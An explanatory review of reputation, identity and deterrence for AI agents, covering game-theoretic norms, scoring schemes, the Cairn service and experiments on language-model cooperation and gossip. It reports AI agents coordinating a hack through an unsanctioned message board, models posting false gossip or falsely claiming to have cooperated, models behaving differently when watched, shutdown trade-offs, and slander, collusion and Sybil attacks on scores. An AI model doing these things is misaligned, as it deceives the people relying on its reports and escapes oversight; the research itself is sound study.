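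A record meant to deter misconduct can identify a party that can bear a loss, such as the operator or developer. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI's actions and a human principal "thin" identity. They think the law needs this link but will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. As an analogy, they argue that punishing only Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage would be perverse, because the company often couldn't have foreseen or prevented the crime, while the employee could have chosen not to commit it.

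One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that people own and AIs run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to keep control away from agents with different goals. A-corps that failed to do this would run out of resources and disappear. A reputation could then attach to the company even if the models running it changed. This is a prediction about incentives, and it depends on the managing AIs being able to recognise which others share their goals.

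Pooling agents' records under their operator helps deter occasional cheating by one agent, but it adds no deterrent against all of them cheating at once. With δ = 0.8, a single agent needed at least 62.5% of later partners to know its record for honesty to be the better strategy. Suppose an operator runs ten agents under one record and one of them cheats. The gain is still 1 point, but all ten now trade with a bad reputation, so the threshold falls to about 51%. If all ten cheat in the same round, the gain is also ten times larger, and the threshold returns to 62.5%.

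A deposit could cover that case, because it doesn't depend on future trade. Skimping gains the supplier 1 point, so a buyer who can prove it half the time needs a deposit worth more than 2 points. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes cryptocurrency deposits that grow as an agent's reputation worsens. It also discusses liability for human sponsors and insurance with premiums based on an agent's history, and recommends relying on sponsors at first. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that owners may escape liability by arguing that they didn't foresee a particular decision, and that an "orphan" AI has no owner to pursue. A buyer can at least avoid orphans by dealing only with agents that have a named sponsor or a deposit.

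### What the proposed identifiers tie together

Most of the recent proposals for agent identifiers focus on the responsible person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes giving every AI agent a persistent identifier and a designated human owner who is accountable for it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) links the user's biometric identity to the agent's identifier and publishes the agent's capabilities, roles and network addresses on a blockchain. It checks both the person operating the agent and the program that is running.

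*Binding Agent ID* is unusual in trying to cover both sides. *AICID* (2026), a scheme for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, records an agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator and its published works. That comes close to a professional track record, but none of these fields would change if the agent were given a new system prompt or set of tools.

Other proposals aim to identify which copy took an action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for identifiers that distinguish individual instances, so that investigators can attribute an action to one of several otherwise identical agents. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that a model fingerprint can't do this because every agent on the same release has the same one. It favors identifiers that cryptography makes unique without a central registry. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*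 (2025) proposes using identifiers to investigate incidents and stop the particular agents that cause harm, but warns that identifiers can be stolen.

Systems that let agents find and trade with each other often fix less about the agent behind a name. In Google's A2A, an agent's operator writes its description and the protocol deliberately hides how the agent runs, while ERC-8004 ties identity to a cryptocurrency wallet. Hu and colleagues object that in both cases the operator can replace everything behind the name. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether identity frameworks for agents would be effective or practical at scale.

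### Does an agent care about its continuation's good name?

Even with a perfect identifier, the agent that cheats today may not be the one that suffers for it. In the repeated purchase at δ = 0.8, cheating gains 1 point now and loses an average of 4 points later, but the loss falls on a later run of the agent, its continuation. An agent that values its continuation's points at less than a quarter of its own will cheat, however accurate the record is. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue more generally in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that repeated interaction may not sustain cooperation among agents that do not care about their continuations' reputations.

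Their experiments try to find out why models cooperate. An agent that gives up credits for a partner may value the partner's welfare, or it may expect something in return. Perrault and Wilder separate the two by changing one thing at a time:

- They tell the model that future partners will see its choices. If it then cooperates more, it is probably cooperating for advantage.
- They let it give away tasks that models prefer to do, which have less use as a resource than credits. Giving these up is better evidence of concern for the partner.
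- They change the partner's description in a way that shouldn't affect what the model stands to gain. A change in behaviour then suggests concern for some partners over others.
- They change the description in a way that should affect the gain. If behaviour stays the same, advantage probably isn't the explanation.

In one simulation, each model instance pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. In one choice, an instance with 9 credits can take a task that pays 1 credit and survive, or give its partner 10,000 credits and shut down. The partner might be a model with different weights, a "continuation" or a "fork". The prompts describe the continuation and the fork in the same words, as an instance with the same weights and context.

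OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol usually accepted its own shutdown to benefit a continuation, but almost never to benefit a fork. It valued credits for either one as highly as credits for itself. Perrault and Wilder interpret the difference over shutdown as concern for partners that seem close to the model. A simpler explanation may be that the model takes "continuation" to mean that it will carry on and so sacrifice nothing. On either reading, one word in the prompt changed whether the model treated a later instance as its own future, and deterrence depends on whether it does.

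When its choices were public, GPT-5.6 Sol put more weight on its partners' credits and gave up preferred tasks more often, though its decisions about shutdown didn't become more generous. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, behaved much the same way and was more generous in public to partners unlike itself. This is evidence that reputation can influence software without a body. The models' weights were frozen and they had no experience of punishment, yet they acted differently when told that a record would follow them.

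Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every partner, and publicity had little effect on its behavior. The main exception was that it was more willing to let a partner shut down if that partner spent its spare resources on video games. A record of such a model's behavior might help a buyer predict its conduct but would do little to improve that conduct.

The setting was plainly artificial, and GLM 5.3 referred to a test or simulation in 19% of its baseline responses. Perrault and Wilder caution that framing can dramatically change how current models behave here, and they offer the work mainly as a method for studying later models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* also expresses scepticism about toy games. It proposes measuring separate properties across many tasks, including "accountability", which covers whether an agent assumes that its reputation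 will matter and can connect distant consequences to present actions. An operator could measure this before relying on reputation to keep an agent honest. A long memory might also help. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite approach to Hu and colleagues by designing an agent with lasting memories, obligations and relationships, partly so that it can build a reputation.

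### Copies that cooperate without a record

Agents that know they are alike may not need a record of past behavior to cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of trials, and never at 100%.

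Let s be the chance that when one player changes its plan, the other, being similar, makes the same change. If both players in the purchase game are cooperating, a player that switches to defection expects 3(1 − s) + 1s = 3 − 2s. Cooperation gives 2, so it is at least as good when s is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player that switches to cooperation expects 2s, which is more than the 1 point from defection when s exceeds 1/2. Similarity above that level therefore makes mutual defection unstable, which neither repetition nor reputation can do.

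Philosophers dispute whether the reasoning is sound. It holds under evidential decision theory, because your own choice is evidence of what a similar player will choose, but fails under causal decision theory, because your choice doesn't cause the other player's. Some models produced the causal argument and defected even at 100% similarity. Kundu and colleagues also found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so a cheat might only need to claim a resemblance.

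Cooperation among near-copies can also harm everyone else. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Even when the purpose is harmless, being alike doesn't help with every task. In the games of *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of one model did well when they had to make the same choice. When they had to make different choices, they still tended to choose the same thing, because neither had an outside signal to break the tie.

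## Judging conduct: rules that turn an action into a good or bad mark

Agents that are not near-copies of each other have to rely on records, and somebody has to judge what goes into them. If a supplier turns down an order, for example, a log can show the refusal but not whether it should count against the supplier. Other suppliers may find the refusal sensible if the buyer often disputes invoices on a pretext.

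An assessment rule turns an observed action, sometimes along with facts about the two parties, into a good or bad mark. An action rule then determines how agents respond to marks. For example, agents might help only partners with good marks. Researchers call the two rules together a social norm.

Most of this research uses the donor's decision from Nowak and Sigmund's model. A donor who helps loses c (1 in the purchase example), and the recipient gains b (2).

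### Image scoring and standing

Under image scoring, helping earns a good mark and refusing earns a bad one, whoever the partner is. The standing rule is the same, except that a donor with a good mark keeps it after refusing a partner with a bad one.

Suppose agent B cheats agent C, who has a good mark. Agent A hears of it and refuses to help B. Later, agent D has to decide whether to help A.

| Event | Image scoring | Standing |
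|---|---|---|
| B cheats C | B gets a bad mark | B gets a bad mark |
| A refuses B | A gets a bad mark | A keeps its good mark |
| D consults A's mark | D refuses A and gets a bad mark too | D helps A and keeps its good mark |

Under image scoring, B's one act of cheating has led to bad marks for two honest agents, and any agent that refuses to help D will get one too. A could have avoided this only by helping a known cheat.

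Mistakes make the problem much worse. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, give an equation for the share of agents with good marks, h, when the wrong mark goes on record with probability μ. Under image scoring, a donor that follows the marks helps with probability h, so it ends up with a good mark with probability

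h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ.

In the long run this must equal h, which gives h = 1/2 for any error rate above zero. Even very rare errors eventually leave half the agents with bad marks. On average, an agent with a bad mark needs help once before its next turn as donor, when it can earn a good mark. Whoever refuses it in the meantime gets a bad mark, so each bad mark leads to one new one on average before it is cleared. Under the most lenient version of standing, in which helping anyone is also good, an agent that follows the norm always earns a good mark unless there is an error. The share of good marks is then 1 − μ, or 99% with 1% errors.

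*A tale of two defectors* (2003) found that standing, unlike image scoring, can support indirect reciprocity even when agents make mistakes. Standing depends on a longer trail of records, but observers don't have to trace it back if marks are stored, because each agent's current mark already reflects how it treated others.

### The agent that never punishes

Game theorists call an agent that helps everyone, including cheats, a second-order free rider. A first-order free rider leaves cooperating to others, while a second-order free rider cooperates but leaves others to punish those who don't. If enough agents help cheats, cheating works better than cooperating.

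Image scoring encourages agents to help cheats. Suppose a good mark brings agent A future help worth V, and B is a cheat. If A helps B, it loses 1 and keeps its mark. If A refuses, it loses the mark, and V with it. A therefore does better to help whenever V is more than 1. The calculation is the same when B is honest, so any mark valuable enough to make A help honest agents will also make it help cheats.

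Under standing, the calculation for an honest partner doesn't change, but A no longer has to sacrifice its good mark to punish a cheat. It can refuse to help and save 1 point. A stricter rule called stern judging also gives A a bad mark for helping a cheat, so A would lose 1 + V by helping B.

This works only if V is greater than 1. When trading continues indefinitely and nearly everyone has a good mark, V equals b, which is 2 here, according to the formula in Glynatsi and colleagues' paper. An agent with a bad mark misses one benefit, on average, before it can regain a good one. Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on whether records should include this information about earlier partners, and simpler rules seem to explain human behaviour better.

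### The leading eight

If a rule also takes the donor's own mark into account, it must cover eight combinations of the donor's mark, the recipient's mark and the donor's action. Each combination can earn a good or bad mark, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. Pairing each of these with each of the 16 possible action rules gives 4,096 norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched them all and found eight that maintain a high level of cooperation and are stable, meaning that a rare agent that acts differently earns less than everyone else.

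These "leading eight" agree on five of the eight marks:

| Situation | Mark for helping | Mark for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Good donor, good recipient | good | bad |
| Good donor, bad recipient | *varies* | good |
| Bad donor, good recipient | good | bad |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | *varies* | *varies* |

Each of the three remaining cells can be marked good or bad, which gives the eight leading norms. Under all eight, agents help recipients with good marks, and agents with good marks refuse to help recipients with bad marks.

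Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, describe the successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. The third row shows apology and forgiveness, because an agent that has cheated can regain its good mark by helping one good recipient. Even so, an agent that cheats and then makes amends can expect to lose overall, since it saves 1 point but misses a benefit of 2 in between. According to Glynatsi and colleagues, people's behaviour seems largely consistent with the principles these norms share, although the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse justified punishment.

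The stability result depends on strong assumptions. Everyone uses the same norm, except for a rare deviant that may act differently but can't change how marks are assigned. Everyone also sees the same marks. Donors may make mistakes and reports may be wrong, but when a report is wrong, the whole population adopts the same wrong mark. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority issuing every mark.

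### When observers keep their own marks

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption that everyone sees the same marks. In their model, each agent keeps a private list of marks for all the others. Each agent other than the donor and recipient sees a given interaction with probability q. Anyone who sees it misreads it with probability ε, independently of the other observers.

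Suppose everyone has a good mark and A helps C, but D misreads this as a refusal. D marks A as bad, while the others still think A is good. If D later refuses A, D considers the refusal justified, but the others mark D as bad for refusing a good agent. If C helps A instead, D must mark C as bad under stern judging, because D thinks A is bad. D then disagrees with the others about C too, although nobody has made a second mistake or broken the rule.

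Hilbe and colleagues calculated whether a group can recover from one such disagreement if no more errors occur. They also simulated populations of 50 agents, with b five times c, q at 90% and ε at 5%. Each agent could follow a leading-eight norm, help everyone or refuse everyone, and agents tended to copy those who earned more. For each norm, the table shows its entries in the three open cells, the chance that a group of 50 recovers and how much of the time the norm prevailed in the simulations.

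| Norm | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Chance of recovery | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad | 100% | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | 100% | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | 100% | 0.5% |
| L4 | good | bad | good | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| L5 | bad | good | good | 100% | 0.5% |
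| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | 98% | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | almost 100% | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | 98% | 50.0% |

When a group fails to recover, one agent and all the others permanently mark each other as bad. This is unlikely after a single error, but recovery is slow, taking about 50 rounds under simple standing and 175 under stern judging. At the simulation's error rate, more than two agents misread each interaction on average, so new disagreements arise long before the old ones clear. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* identifies the first open cell, the mark for helping a bad recipient, as the key factor in how fast a group recovers.

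Simple standing recovers quickly but almost never prevailed, because it is one of the norms (L3 to L6) under which two cheats can earn good marks by refusing to help each other. In mixed populations, agents using these norms gave good marks to between 31% and 50% of the agents that never helped anyone. L8 prevailed half the time, but its followers ended up marking everyone as bad and never cooperated.

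Consistent standing did best by a wide margin. But when all agents used it and saw every interaction, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate exceeded 5%.

Forgiveness can make matters worse if agents forgive independently. In simulations for *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, agents using L1 marked 11.6% of their own kind as bad at a 5% misreading rate. When they also turned 5% of their bad marks into good ones at random, the figure rose to 12.5%, because an agent that forgives a cheat thinks worse of those who still refuse to help it. Graded marks look like a more promising remedy, as Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*.

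### What the judges have to share

When A refuses to cooperate with B, A keeps its good reputation only if the observers also think B is bad and use a rule that excuses the refusal. A therefore has to know what the observers believe B did, not just what B did, and how they will judge the refusal. This means both the rule and the marks have to be common ground.

Agents can judge the same refusal differently because they use different rules or have different information. Suppose A refuses to help an agent that cheated. Under standing, the refusal is justified, but a partner that uses image scoring will count it against A even if it knows about the cheating. If both follow standing but only A heard about the cheating, A's partner will think the refusal was unprovoked.

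A platform that publishes one official mark per agent solves the second problem. An honest supplier can look up its mark and, if it is wrong, repair it with its next order, whereas it may never find out about a bad mark on somebody's private list. Publishing marks doesn't solve the first problem if the buyers who supply them use different rules or different scales, such as ratings out of five and out of a hundred. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that norms that fail with private information might sustain full cooperation if agents share and discuss what they saw. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents do this through public gossip.

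### Agents that learn how to judge

Agents can also work out a shared rule for themselves. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to do this with a method called Learning with Reputation Reward, or LR2. Each agent has two networks. One decides whether to cooperate, based on the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. The other gives each neighbour a mark between 0 and 1. An agent's reputation is a running average of the marks its neighbours give it.

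The reputation also changes the reward from which the first network learns:

reward = payoff × [β + (1 − β) × reputation].

With β at 0.6, an agent with a reputation of 0 learns as if it had earned only 60% of its payoff. If cheating a cooperator pays 1.3 and mutual cooperation pays 1, the cheat's reward falls to 0.78, which is less than the reward for mutual cooperation.

The second network learns which marks lead to higher payoffs for its own agent after the neighbours adjust their behaviour. Its training also penalises disagreement with other agents' marks. A small penalty produced the most cooperation. In the hardest games tested, cooperation was lowest when agreement had as much weight as payoffs.

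Ren and colleagues placed 400 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours, and had them play several kinds of game. The table gives the share of cooperative moves after training. "Temptation" is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, and "loss" is what the cheated agent loses.

| Game | No reputation | Reputation visible only | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, temptation 1.1, loss 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
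| Prisoner's dilemma, temptation 1.3, loss 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Stag hunt, temptation 0.9, loss 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag hunt, temptation 0.7, loss 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The middle column comes closest to giving agents reputation as an explicit input. Seeing reputations was enough for agents to cooperate in the stag hunts and the mild prisoner's dilemma. In the harsher dilemma, they cooperated only when the training procedure also reduced the rewards of agents with bad reputations. A marketplace can't normally reduce the training rewards of another company's agent, although fees or deposits might have a similar effect. These were small networks trained from scratch, so language models may respond differently.

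Learned judgment was not always better than a fixed rule, either. Ren and colleagues write that LR2 "consistently outperforms" the fixed rules they tested, but their own results for a loss of 0.33 contradict this:

| Rule | Temptation 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
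| Stern judging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simple standing did better than LR2 at the two highest temptations. LR2 never did much better than image scoring, perhaps because the agents had learned a similar rule. They gave defectors marks close to 0 and cooperators much higher ones.

The results also depend heavily on the setup. At a temptation of 1.30, raising β from 0.6 to 0.7 cut cooperation from 82% to 15%, and giving each agent eight neighbours instead of four cut it to 1%. Random pairing with one partner per round, which is closer to a market, produced 99% cooperation. But all of these agents had learned to care about reputation in the same way. When 10% of the agents on the grid ignored reputation and pursued only their payoffs, cooperation fell from 82% to 35%, and when 30% did, it disappeared. In a market where each developer trains its own agents, the share that ignores reputation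 could easily be higher than that.

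## Combining marks into a score and passing them on

A supplier with 212 completed orders may have 212 separate marks, so a purchasing agent comparing three suppliers needs a short summary of each one's record. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that eBay's feedback forum adds up positive and negative ratings. Sums favour sellers with more marks. If each bad mark cancels a good one, a seller with 300 good marks and 100 bad ones gets the same 200 points as a seller with 200 good marks and no bad ones. Percentages don't reflect the number of marks, so a seller with a single good mark has 100% and ranks above a seller with 199 out of 200.

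### The Beta score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a score that avoids both problems. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives its basic form:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent with no history scores 1/2, or 0.5. One good report raises that to 2/3, or 0.67. Eighteen good reports and two bad ones give 19/22, or 0.86.

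The added 1 and 2 come from probability theory. Suppose the supplier does each order well with some fixed chance, and the buyer at first treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each report makes some values more plausible and others less. These plausibilities form a curve called a Beta distribution, and its average is the score, which is also the chance that the next order goes well. In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, and real reports gradually outweigh them.

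A report can be partly good and partly bad, so a buyer who is half satisfied can add 0.5 to both the good and the bad totals. Jøsang and Ismail also allow reports on expensive orders to count for more. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up through honest sales and by praising each other. If those earlier sales were cheap, weighting by value would have made the ratings count for much less.

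A score can also weight each report by the rater's own record. Under Jøsang and Ismail's formula, a good report from a rater with five good marks and no bad ones counts as 0.63 of a report. From a rater with three good and three bad marks, it counts as 0.29, and from a newcomer it counts as nothing. This weighting assumes that agents who trade well also report honestly, which may not be true. EigenTrust, a method designed for file-sharing networks, applies the same idea to all agents at once, so that trust in an agent depends on how much others trust the agents that vouch for it. It needs a few agents that everyone trusts from the start, to break up groups that vouch only for each other.

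Another option is to discard ratings that differ too much from the majority's. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) points out that in a Sybil attack, where one party rates under many false identities, this filter discards honest buyers' ratings because they become the minority.

### Why the number of reports matters

A supplier with five good reports and no bad ones scores 6/7, or 0.86, the same as the supplier with 18 good and two bad. But under the Beta distribution, there is a 12% chance that the supplier with five reports does fewer than 70% of its orders well, compared with 3% for the supplier with 20.

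The difference is greater in the middle of the scale. A supplier with ten good and ten bad reports scores 0.5, the same as a newcomer with no reports. The newcomer has a one-in-five chance of doing more than 80% of its orders well, while the other supplier's chance is about one in a thousand. A buyer with a small order that it can afford to lose might reasonably try the newcomer.

Buyers also need the counts to combine records. Suppose one marketplace has the five good reports and another has the 18 good and two bad, all about the same supplier. Averaging the two scores gives 0.86 again. Adding the reports gives 24/27, or 0.89, because 25 reports justify more confidence than either set alone. Jøsang and Ismail add records together, provided no report counts twice.

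### What forgetting gains and loses

The supplier whose operator switched to a cheaper model had two disputes in its first 200 orders and seven in the next 12, but its Beta score is still 0.95.

To fix this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of all earlier reports by a forgetting factor each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, the supplier's score falls to about 0.57 if the disputes are spread evenly through each period. But the total weight never exceeds ten reports, so even a supplier with 10,000 perfect orders can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92. Rare failures are also hard to see, because a botched job counts for less than half a report after seven more orders.

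If reports lose weight with time rather than with each new order, designers must decide what happens to an agent that stops working. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, keeps an inactive agent's score the same but reduces the number of reports behind it. A buyer can then see that the supplier used to be good and that the evidence is old. If the score instead returns gradually to neutral, the buyer loses that information, and a cheat can recover by waiting. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for weighting agents that debate an answer, partly prevents such recovery, because an agent with a record of suspicious behaviour regains influence only after making enough further proposals without a new warning.

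### Cairn, a reputation service for agents

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a public service where agents can look up and rate tools, data sources and other agents (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026).

Before using a tool, an agent asks Cairn for the tool's score, which is a number with a confidence level. It can also request the individual ratings, the tool's history, or a ranking of similar tools by a single quality such as speed or cost. If the agent has no particular tool in mind, it can describe its task, and Cairn searches the reasons earlier raters wrote for their ratings.

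Afterwards, the agent submits a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless), using a written description of each level. It gives the rating a weight of 1 if it used the tool and 0.5 if it only inspected it. It can also describe the task, explain its rating and score seven separate qualities, including how much text the tool makes a language model process. Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that automates this by having a small model read an excerpt of each result and rate it.

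Cairn keeps a good total and a bad total for each tool or agent. A full-weight rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the good total and 0.2 to the bad one, and both totals halve every three days. Cairn calculates the Beta score from what remains, then moves it towards 0.5 if few ratings are left:

confidence = n / (n + 3)

published score = confidence × Beta score + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

Here n is the total weight of the ratings after decay. The table shows a supplier that receives 20 ratings at once, 18 perfect and two the worst possible, and none after that.

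| Days since the ratings | Weight left (n) | Beta score | Confidence | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Cairn does not recommend anything with a confidence below 0.3, and this supplier's confidence falls to that level after about 12 days. Such fast decay makes sense for a web service that many agents use every day and that may break at any time. It would not suit a translation supplier that does one large job a month, because the supplier would look like a newcomer every time. Bad ratings fade as fast as good ones.

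### Cairn under attack

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where each agent picks a partner, gets a right or wrong answer, and rates the partner. For agents that were merely unreliable, the final scores differed from the true success rates by only 0.017 on average.

Some agents always gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully, and how well the scores exposed them depended on how the other agents chose partners. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which penalises both missed cheats and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused any partner with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2, because agents that nobody hires get no new ratings. Refusing low-rated partners is the most obvious way to use a score, so a market may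 need someone to keep testing doubtful suppliers, perhaps with small orders.

Two other kinds of agent gave false ratings. Slanderers gave everyone a 0, and colluders gave each other a 1 and all outsiders a 0. The scores withstood both while the attackers were a minority. As slanderers approached half the population, the system went from falsely accusing almost no honest agents to accusing nearly all of them. Chard and colleagues found a similar collapse once colluders were no longer a minority.

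Camouflaged agents answered correctly at first, then always incorrectly. The scoring detected 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. But as their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again, so each new detection required some agent to receive another wrong answer.

### Cairn in use

When Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function, the live service held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, or about four each. They entered 894 recorded tasks, and the tool that the agent had used was among the first five results 65% of the time. For tools with mostly bad ratings, this fell to 34%, because descriptions of failures resemble the original task less closely. An agent that searches by task may therefore miss warnings about bad tools, and a tool's absence from the results doesn't mean that it is safe.

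The production case study used Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Chard and colleagues had a language model, Gemma-4-31B, rate three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% averaged below 0.35. These averages barely correlated with upvotes (0.03) or with "karma", the platform's own popularity score (0.02). Median karma was 116 for the high-rated agents and 117 for the low-rated ones.

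The study shows that popularity on Moltbook is a poor substitute for judging what agents write. A second model, Claude Sonnet, re-rated 3,306 comments and mostly agreed with Gemma (correlation 0.85), so the ratings don't just reflect one model's judgments. The low-rated agents' usual faults were low effort and self-promotion. But both judges were language models, and they rated comments rather than completed work, so the ratings don't show whether a high-rated agent would deliver 400 translated pages. The averages are also not Cairn's published scores, which three half-weight ratings can move only to between 0.43 and 0.57.

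### Gossip instead of a score

Cairn keeps the raters' reasons alongside the score, while ALIGN, a system by Zhu and colleagues, has no score. The recipient of an action chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of up to 150 words about what its partner did. All agents can read every earlier message before they act, but only the pair involved sees the action itself. Zhu and colleagues prompt each agent to care only about its own long-term payoff.

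Zhu and colleagues first worked out in theory when this could succeed. In their donation game, agents take turns as donor and recipient, always with new partners. As in the earlier models, the threshold for cooperation is c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. Here it applies to γ, the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. The experiments used c = 1 and b = 5, which put the threshold at 0.2, and set γ to 0.99. The proof relies on recipients reporting truthfully, but they have only a weak reason to do so, because a recipient's message doesn't affect its own payoff whether it lies or not.

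The experiment covered eight models, with five runs each. The table shows how often donors gave in the donation game, where each of nine agents made four decisions as donor. In the open-ended version, agents were told in the prompt that rounds would continue indefinitely.

| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Known last round, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
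| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Gossip increased giving in all eight models. With gossip, cooperation averaged 86% in the donation game but 65% in a prisoner's dilemma with five agents, where Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time. Gossip also generally raised earnings in an investment game, in which a partner receives triple the amount invested and decides how much to return, and in a market where sellers choose the quality of their goods.

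Some of the effect may come from the prompts. With gossip, the agent reads a warning that its partner will publish a message that could change how others treat it, while without gossip it reads that no message will follow. The warning alone might make an agent more careful, whatever the messages contain.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, while chat models often cooperate when it doesn't. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models almost always defected, as theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini kept giving. But the two groups overlap, since two chat models also defected throughout that version, and the reasoning models Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 gave less in the open-ended game than three of the four chat models. The cleanest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zhu and colleagues ran both with and without reasoning. With gossip, reasoning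 raised its cooperation from 94% to 100% in the open-ended donation game and from 68% to 100% in the open-ended prisoner's dilemma.

### When the gossip is false

Some agents published false messages without being told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite received nothing from an agent called Jack but publicly thanked him for cooperating. Qwen3 received a donation from an agent also called Jack but announced that he had defected and said others should refuse to help him until he changed.

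Cooperation stayed high in many runs despite such errors, and Zhu and colleagues say that agents check gossip against their own experience. This check is limited in the donation game because the same two agents never meet twice. An agent that hears about Jack before dealing with him has no experience of him to compare with the gossip. It can only work out which speakers to distrust, for example because they once lied about the agent itself.

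Zhu and colleagues also added cheats. When one agent always defected and never posted a message, the others gave it less and less as complaints accumulated. In another test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. In a third test, donors could report on their own behaviour. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and reported honestly, while some weaker models defected, claimed to have cooperated, and earned less.

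To see whether the wording mattered, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents hadn't been told which digit meant "good". Even when they had been told, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. So part of the advantage of gossip is that the meaning of a sentence like "I strongly condemn this" is already common ground, whereas the meaning of a digit has to be established first. The comparison doesn't show whether the rest of the advantage comes from the facts in a message, its tone or its advice.

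### Gossip that travels from neighbour to neighbour

ALIGN's messages reach everyone at once, but in a large market, news may spread gradually and never reach some agents. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) models this with small learning agents instead of language models. Each agent has an opinion of every other agent, from −1 to 1. It raises or lowers the opinion after seeing how the other behaves, then replaces it with the average opinion among all agents within a certain distance, including itself. This averaging rule is called the DeGroot model.

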